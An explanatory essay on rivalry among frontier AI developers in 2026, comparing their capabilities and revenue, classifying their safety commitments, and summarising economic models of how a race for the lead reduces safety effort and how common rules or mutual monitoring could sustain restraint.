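# Rivalry among AI developers and the credibility of their safety commitments

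## The competing developers and the promises they make

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, compete for customers, capital, staff, computing power and the technical lead. They also promise the public that they will develop these systems safely. The promises can conflict with the competition, because a company that tests a model for another month, or decides not to sell it, gives its rivals time to get ahead. There are five frontier developers in the United States and several more in China. Anyone who deals with them, including the other developers, has to decide how far to believe what each of them says about safety.

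SpaceX, the rocket company headed by Elon Musk, invested in xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, and merged with it in 2026. Musk has called Claude, the chatbot of the rival developer Anthropic, "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July he conceded Anthropic was ahead of everyone. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him saying on a podcast in September that when people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". By November he was joking about the idea that Anthropic might build the superintelligence it fears. Throughout this time SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic, which accounted for about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in IBTimes UK's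 *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Musk therefore warns about other developers as a competitor and a supplier, but he has also endorsed a slowdown that would bind his own company.

### Who competes, and how close they are

The American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceX (Grok). Documents now call SpaceX's AI unit either SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI, but the older name, xAI, is clearer. The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot (Kimi), Z.AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek.

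The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are very close in measured capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many tests into one scale, and Parekh's late-November newsletter comparison, *AI* (2026), puts the best public models of both companies at about 174. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. When Epoch launched the index, it observed that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. If that still holds, September's two-point gap corresponded to tasks about a third longer. The top score then rose eight points in about twelve weeks, a pace at which two points take three weeks. This estimate is rough, since it uses a single interval and the index's past values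 change as Epoch adds data, but it suggests that a developer could lose the lead through a delay of only a few weeks.

Rankings are just as unstable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, ranked Meta third among developers on 4 September, followed by SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.AI and, in seventh place, Google. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached the top of the same index by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only when users run it at maximum effort; one setting lower, the top models tie at 62. A high rank also doesn't mean that a model can do a job unaided. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports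 that Epoch tried six models, including the two leaders, on its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee.

It is harder to tell how far behind the Chinese developers are. In July, Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. In September, when the two leading American models scored 53, Artificial Analysis gave 42 to Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash, 40 to Alibaba's newest Qwen and 36 to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch warns that makers of open-weight models seem to tune more aggressively for the tests, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

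Ranking the developers by revenue gives a different order from ranking them by test scores. Anthropic sold $17 billion of services in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, which takes the OpenAI figure from press reports because OpenAI does not publish its accounts. Anthropic sought business customers from the start, while OpenAI built its position on consumers. Meta mostly uses its models to strengthen its advertising and social media, and it can undercut both companies on price. It charges $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its small Muse Ember model, while the far more capable Fable 5.2 costs $8.

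The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, now compete for money from the same investors. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* notes that its share price has become a benchmark for OpenAI, which private investors value at about $1.25 trillion. Much of the money goes to computing power. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Staff are also scarce, and some leave, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did.

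The rivals also need one another. Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic, and Shivam's *AI in 2026* reports that Google sells its own AI chips to nearly 100 outside customers. The companies also release models fast. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* lists twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 so far that year.

### Safety effort, and why little of it shows

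*Safety effort* is the money, computing power, staff and delay that a developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say it consists of testing systems during development, studying their likely effects on society before release, delaying a release until there is enough evidence that the system is safe, and abandoning projects that cannot meet that standard. They also count lost income as a cost, as when a carmaker makes its self-driving cars less appealing to buyers by capping their speed, or a company gives up all sales of a certain kind of facial recognition system by declining to build it.

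Anthropic and OpenAI took several kinds of safety measures with their autumn 2026 releases. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, outside examiners tested it, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic sells a second version of the same underlying model, Mythos 5.2, for cybersecurity and biomedical research, and organisations have to apply for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it has approved. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said in the autumn that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google,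 Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Outsiders can see restricted releases and announced pauses, but not how many weeks of testing a model received, what share of the computing power went to testing, or whether managers overruled the testers. A buyer cannot work this out from the product. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer to an airline passenger, who cannot judge the aviation software, and add that the decisions of neural networks are notoriously hard to explain even for specialists. Safety work is also hard to separate from commercial work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could count that work under either heading. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools, which is more than outsiders usually get, but the terms allow specified confidential information to be redacted.

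A developer's visible actions can have more than one explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI had deferred the listing by the middle of the year, amid reports that its revenue had fallen behind Anthropic's. Both reasons may be true. To count the delay as safety effort, an outsider would need to know how much each reason mattered, which only a few people at OpenAI could say.

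### Four kinds of safety commitment

A *safety commitment* is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety, whether or not the law enforces it. Commitments differ most in who can hold the developer to them, and this divides them into four kinds.

The weakest kind of promise is a statement by an executive. The best-known examples date from Saturday, 12 September 2026, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) follows them hour by hour. At ten in the morning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers need to pace the improvement of their models. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it an hour later and added "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called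 the direction correct but said that the details needed working through. None of these statements was binding, but such statements do leave a record. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that a group of nonprofits sued the five American developers in November, asking a San Francisco court to stop further development. The nonprofits used the executives' warnings against them, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes.

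A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one. It is more specific than a speech, so outsiders can compare it with what the company later does, although the company can change the policy.

Several developers can make the same promise at once in a joint voluntary pledge, as six technology companies did when they signed the White House Accord in September 2026. This has an advantage over a framework because each signatory knows what the others have promised. No court will enforce the pledge, but a signatory that breaks it risks embarrassment in front of the others and the government.

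The fourth kind is a legal duty. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they do not. A public official can now enforce a promise that a company could previously drop at will, although the company still writes most of the content. The nonprofits' lawsuit would go much further, since it asks a court to find a duty to stop in general law on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

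### Meaning a promise and being able to keep it

People who argue about AI companies often confuse whether a developer means what it says with whether its situation will let it act on what it says. They answer the first question with evidence about the second.

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry or some of its firms shape rules to their own advantage. On this reasoning, a company that fails to slow down was never sincere about wanting to.

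Sacks's test cannot distinguish a sincere developer from an insincere one, because competition may lead both to carry on as before. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He thinks the developers see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, even on sincere executives, and AI stocks fell in the days after the September statements.

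A developer may keep a safety promise for commercial reasons, so a kept promise is not proof of good motives. For example, a developer that limits a hacking tool to vetted customers may care about misuse, but it may also have found that these are the customers who pay.

Amodei's essay says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party; beyond that, those projects would pull ahead. This condition is reasonable if one accepts his view of the stakes, but it is also convenient, because outsiders cannot measure the lead well enough to say when it has run out. Legum calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development. That is a fair point about conduct, but it does not establish motive, for the reason Martin gives.

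Askell and colleagues suggest a way to proceed without first settling what motivates companies. They mostly treat companies as if only profit drove them, though they say outright that they do not believe this. They reason that other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will nearly always lead companies to take more care, so the profit-only case is close to the worst one. They also warn that treating companies this way can help to make the assumption true. As three OpenAI employees, they had some interest in saying that companies have other motives, but the method does not depend on trusting them. Executives' sincerity matters only if a promise would not survive in a company that cared only about profit, and then the evidence for that sincerity matters a great deal.

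Evidence about ability is much easier to find because revenue, contracts, test scores and laws are largely public. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million, and the company is training its next model, Grok-5, in one of the data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not commit him to slowing down, either alone or with every other developer. SpaceX would fall further behind if it slowed down alone, but would have time to catch up if every developer did.

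## How a race for the lead reduces safety effort

Months before their statements of September 2026, Hassabis and Amodei described the dilemma that Connor Martin sees between developers. At the World Economic Forum in January, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard when each side wants it.

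Economists study how a race affects safety effort using models in which imaginary companies choose how fast to go and how careful to be. These models can show when a company that cared only about profit would cut its safety effort, but they cannot predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do. Askell and colleagues assume such a profit-driven company as a near-worst case.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that economists still build on. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

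A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is *enmity* and measures from 0 to 1 how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be purely commercial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and mentions two reasons a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: coming first may bring only a modest advantage, and a disaster may threaten the wider economy it depends on.

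Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the strongest team leads the next one by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, winning is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore undercut the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

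s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

For example, if the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the second team 0.6, the gap between them, Δ, is 0.2. With enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the teams are equally capable and there is any enmity, safety falls to zero. This is a *race to the bottom*, in which each competitor cuts safety effort because it expects the others to do so.

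Adding teams tends to shrink the capability gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the winner's safety level averages 1/(n + 1) for n teams, which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams know more about one another, a result its abstract highlights as surprising. In the same two-team example, if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half. With full information, the winner's safety level averages only a third, because teams can see when the race is close, which is when cutting safety helps them most.

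The formula explains why a narrow lead is dangerous, but it should not be used to calculate any developer's safety level. The teams in this model choose once, with no chance to react, and give up a unit of speed for every unit of safety. Applied literally to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are level on Epoch AI's index, the formula would give an alarming result.

### What a developer needs in return for a month's delay

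Delay is one form of safety effort, and Gan (2026) works out when a developer would accept it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a *takeoff period* that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A developer that devotes more computing power to capability research reaches the end of the period sooner.

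A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Each developer's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. H is the *cumulative hazard*, the monthly risks added up over the takeoff period and averaged across developers. The second factor reduces the value of arriving late. T is the number of months the developer takes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. In the last factor, B is what the developer is worth if it survives, Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. Gan sets Π at three times B.

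A developer's chance of winning the prize depends only on how far ahead of or behind its rivals it is. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals would win 55% of the time instead of 33%. If all three arrived a month earlier, their odds would not change. Any chance of winning that a developer gains by speeding up comes from its rivals.

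Delay can make the takeoff period safer because safety research accumulates. In the baseline, a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means living longer with models that are already dangerous, which adds to the cumulative hazard. The *value of a month* is Gan's term for the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

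When three developers are level, one that waits another month loses 0.25% of its expected value through discounting and another 2.5% through its lower chance of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. Its wait reduces the industry's hazard by only a third as much as if all three waited. The developer therefore waits only if the hazard reduction from all three waiting would be worth more than three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, of its expected value.

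If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the cost of waiting would be only 0.25%, and the developer would wait for anything above 0.75%. A *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once, lowers the hurdle further. All three then wait together and get the whole reduction in hazard, so it is worth waiting for anything above 0.25%. The step from 0.25% to 0.75% comes from what Gan calls the *hazard externality*: part of the risk that a developer's speed creates falls on others, and so does not restrain that developer. In general, for N developers, the racing hurdle is

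Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the baseline, κ is 0.075 a month and π is one half.

The hurdle determines how fast developers go. Gan's results for different cases are as follows.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
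|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Most of the figures for three racing developers are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50% research share. At that share the value of a month is 8.3%, so Gan set the strength of the contest to make 8.3% the hurdle. The model takes the 18 months as given and calculates how much slower the developers would go under a common rule.

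That rule would nearly halt capability research. It allows such research less than a thousandth of computing power, and the takeoff period ends after 69 months only because the supply of computing power doubles every six months. No government or group of companies has proposed anything so strict in the events described so far. If the rule may lengthen the period by at most 12 months, the best version gives capability research 7.7% of computing power, with a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

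### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

*Unilateral restraint* means slowing down or spending more on safety without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Gan models this by holding one of the three developers at a low research share and letting the other two respond. When that developer's share is held at 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that would occur if all three adopted the same limit. Milder limits achieve a similar fraction. At a 5% research share, the chance of catastrophe is 65%, compared with 40% if all three adopted the limit. At 10%, it is 68%, compared with 52%.

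Most of this benefit comes from the restrained developer's own slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61% under the model's hazard formula. The rivals' response therefore accounts for about four of the 18 percentage points.

With the same figures in the payoff formula, the developer that goes down to 0.06% sees its expected payoff fall by about a fifth. It arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of the prize. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because the rivals are safer and more likely to win. Under a common rule, each of the three would have an expected payoff more than three times what it gets from racing.

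But a developer that takes the less extreme step of cutting its research share to 5% loses only a few percent of its expected payoff by the same calculation, because its own better chance of survival makes up for most of the lost prize. In this model, a company could therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points with little loss to itself. That weakens the common argument that a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone, at least for modest slowdowns in a very dangerous scenario. The calculation leaves out customers and investors, who might punish even a modest delay.

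Whether rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to what a surviving company is worth without it, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers the threshold is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a small amount of restraint brings no response. With five, the number of American frontier developers, rivals would slow down only if the ratio were greater than 15.

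*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, when one firm convincingly commits to going more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, that is one of several possible responses. A developer that promises to set an example is therefore assuming that its rivals will follow, and the models differ on when they will.

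### Safety spending, open publication and the White House Accord

When all developers are made to devote more resources to safety, they respond by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing developers put all the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

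More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it added a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord, whose signatories promised safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Each developer still faces the 8.3% hurdle, so in the model the Accord does not slow the race. It can lower the risk only by improving safety effort, within the limits just described. This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that an audit can never delay a release. If a bad audit result delayed a real AI system by two months, the Accord would affect speed.

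Complete openness would do much more. If every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each developer would have to take into account all the hazard its research added. Gan shows that the developers would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without enforcement.

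In practice, AI developers are much less open than this. A company that releases its work months after doing the research has a head start for those months, and it can keep some of the work private. Chinese developers release open-weight models, but a finished model doesn't reveal everything its makers learned in building it. Findings published by American companies would also reach foreign rivals, which the theoretical model leaves out.

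### When rivals can watch and respond

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its speed once and cannot respond to its rivals. A voluntary pledge to go slowly therefore collapses, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Real developers can respond when a rival speeds up, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this ability can be enough to sustain a pledge.

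In the model, two firms can each choose any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

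The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, which expresses the danger of racing from the threshold onwards as a single constant rate. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows down. Between these two values, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, and each outcome is stable once both firms expect it.

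In one of their examples, which falls in this middle range, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. A loss of only about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

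The firms can avoid this race by threatening each other. Both keep pace with safety as long as neither has raced, and if either does, both race forever. The threat works if the firms do better when both keep pace than when both race. Under that condition, even a company that cares only about profit can credibly promise in public to slow down if others do, because keeping the promise is in its interest as long as its rival does the same. This is the main disagreement with Gan, who acknowledges that the results could change if developers respond to one another over time. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, though, and the threat may not work when a firm has four rivals.

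The threat also depends on catching a rival that cheats. Suppose firms see each other's capabilities only when a model goes on sale, L months after it exists. A firm that secretly goes at full speed can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. In the middle range, the agreement survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an *embedded evaluator*, an outside examiner who works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, could shorten this lag.

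Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information makes the race more dangerous. In that older model, competitors learn how close the race is and then make a single, final choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see, so a firm that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate. Their model is more realistic for frontier developers, which release new AI models every few weeks. The effect in the older model is still possible, because news that a rival has caught up may lead a company to shorten its testing.

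Better safety research also has different effects in the two recent models. In Gan's model, it makes speed less dangerous, and developers use some of that gain to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it makes the threshold rise faster, so firms can grow faster without danger. They then give up less by keeping pace with the threshold, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether developers treat a safety standard as a limit or as one consideration among many.

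Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help in this model, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

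### More competitors, more money

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason than Gan. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and when more firms divide it, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. In Gan's model, each new developer has its own computing power and the share spent on safety doesn't change, so new competitors make the race riskier by making each developer less willing to wait.

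That result partly depends on how one counts risk. In the table above, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, developers may slow down as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

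Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive can therefore sincerely say in public that the race is a bad bet for everyone and still take part. A company in this position would also have a selfish reason to want rules that bind the whole industry.

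Extra money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. It can make the outcome safer when there are fewer firms than that critical number, because each has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous when there are more. Nobody knows whether the five American developers are above or below the critical number, because that depends on things no one has measured, such as the value of winning.

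The price of computing power has a similarly uncertain effect on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that can choose how much to spend on safety, unlike those in Gan's model. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. Otherwise it makes them less safe, so a tax on chips could backfire.

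Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a leader with a big enough advantage can take full safety precautions without losing the race. Subsidising a developer usually helps if it takes safety *much* more seriously than its rivals, in the sense of believing it harder to achieve, but often makes things worse if it takes safety only somewhat more seriously. A developer that asks for investment or public money because it is the careful one therefore has to show that it differs more than slightly from its rivals.

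### Changing the assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk or of any developer's capabilities. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction, and Gan reports checking all of its output. The central formulas are simple enough to check by hand. The assumptions deserve more doubt than the algebra, starting with the 75% chance of catastrophe.

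Gan also ran the model at 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. The racing hurdle then falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. Those figures cover all futures, including ones without a rapid takeoff, so the right number for this model should be higher. Even so, the results vary a good deal across the range of serious estimates.

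The explanation for the race changes most, depending on the assumed chance of catastrophe and the order in which the causes are removed. Gan's abstract leads with the finding that removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap between racing and a common rule. This holds only at a 75% chance of catastrophe and only if the contest is removed first. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. At a 25% chance of catastrophe the average is 44%, and below about 12% the contest is not needed to explain why developers in the model race. Making the prize smaller might therefore slow the race less than a government expects.

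The finding that competitors go faster than they would choose to go together is much more robust. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, the value of a month at the racing speed is 0.63%. That is too little to slow down a developer acting alone, but more than twice the 0.25% that Gan's common rule requires. The value shrinks in proportion to the cumulative hazard, so it falls below 0.25% only when the chance of catastrophe is under about 4%. Developers deciding together would then see no reason to go slower than the racing speed either. The common rule serves only the companies' own interests, and counting the harm to everyone else would favour an even slower pace.

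The assumption of a single prize is less secure. Halving the effect of a head start in Gan's model cuts the research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while doubling it raises the research share to its maximum and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Gan did not measure this effect from market data. Events in 2026 suggest the effect may be modest. Anthropic outsold OpenAI while the two were nearly level in capability, and Google climbed from seventh place to first on one index within about two months. But investors would be unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power if they thought being ahead was worth little.

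People may race even when their unsafe development puts only themselves at risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players bore the risk of their own unsafe development. Fear of falling behind still contributed to unsafe choices.

If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes developers settle on a 50% research share. With the baseline contest, they race at the maximum instead. Gan cites forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months, so the takeoff period could be that short.

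Gan's model fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so it can explain why developers refuse to delay but not why they might cut their safety budgets. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can explain those cuts, because in them developers gain speed by taking fewer precautions. A developer under pressure could cut its safety budget or refuse to delay, so a company that protects its budget may still be releasing AI models too early.

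Gan's model also assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. A real company that slowed its capability research could sell the computing power this freed, which makes restraint less costly than the model suggests. Customers may also pay extra for a safer AI model, which would lower the cost further, or leave for a rival with a better one, which would raise it.

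## When the market rewards safety

A company that sells an unsafe product may lose customers, pay damages, provoke new regulation and find it harder to hire. These risks give companies in most industries a reason to spend money on safety even if they care only about profit. Askell and colleagues think AI developers also have this incentive, but that it is weaker for them and that competition can weaken it further by making speed more valuable.

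The value of speed depends on what a developer gains by being first. The first company to sell a new technology can keep its methods secret, make it inconvenient for users to switch, and hire scarce researchers before others do. A later company can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better, in which case a developer loses less by taking time for safety than people assume. They say their own analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

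### Customers, courts, insurers and staff

Customers reward safety fully only if they know how dangerous a product is and bear the harm themselves. Suppose a fault in an AI model costs each business using it $50 a month. If the businesses know this, they will pay up to $50 a month more for a model without the fault, and the developer will fix it if the repair costs less than $50 a month per customer. If they don't know, the developer earns nothing extra by fixing it.

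Business customers come closest to meeting these conditions. A company that uses Claude to write software soon finds out when the code fails and can switch to another developer's model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 because its models had become less useful relative to its rivals'. Users disliked three versions of Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months. Customers evidently notice quality, which includes reliability but not every kind of safety.

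Individual users are in a weaker position. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Users bear this harm themselves, but they can't weigh it when choosing a chatbot because nobody can tell them how large it is.

Other harms fall on people who never chose the product. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An organisation that loses data in such an attack may not be an Anthropic customer, so its loss may not affect what anyone pays for Claude.

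Liability law can fill this gap by making a company pay for harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues cite the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. But liability only works if victims can trace the harm to the developer, the law holds the developer responsible, and the developer has enough money to pay. When Askell and colleagues wrote, it was unclear who should pay for harm that autonomous systems cause to the public.

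An insurer that covers a developer against such claims has its own reason to demand safety, and can charge careless developers more. It needs a record of past claims to set prices, and enough capital to pay out. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

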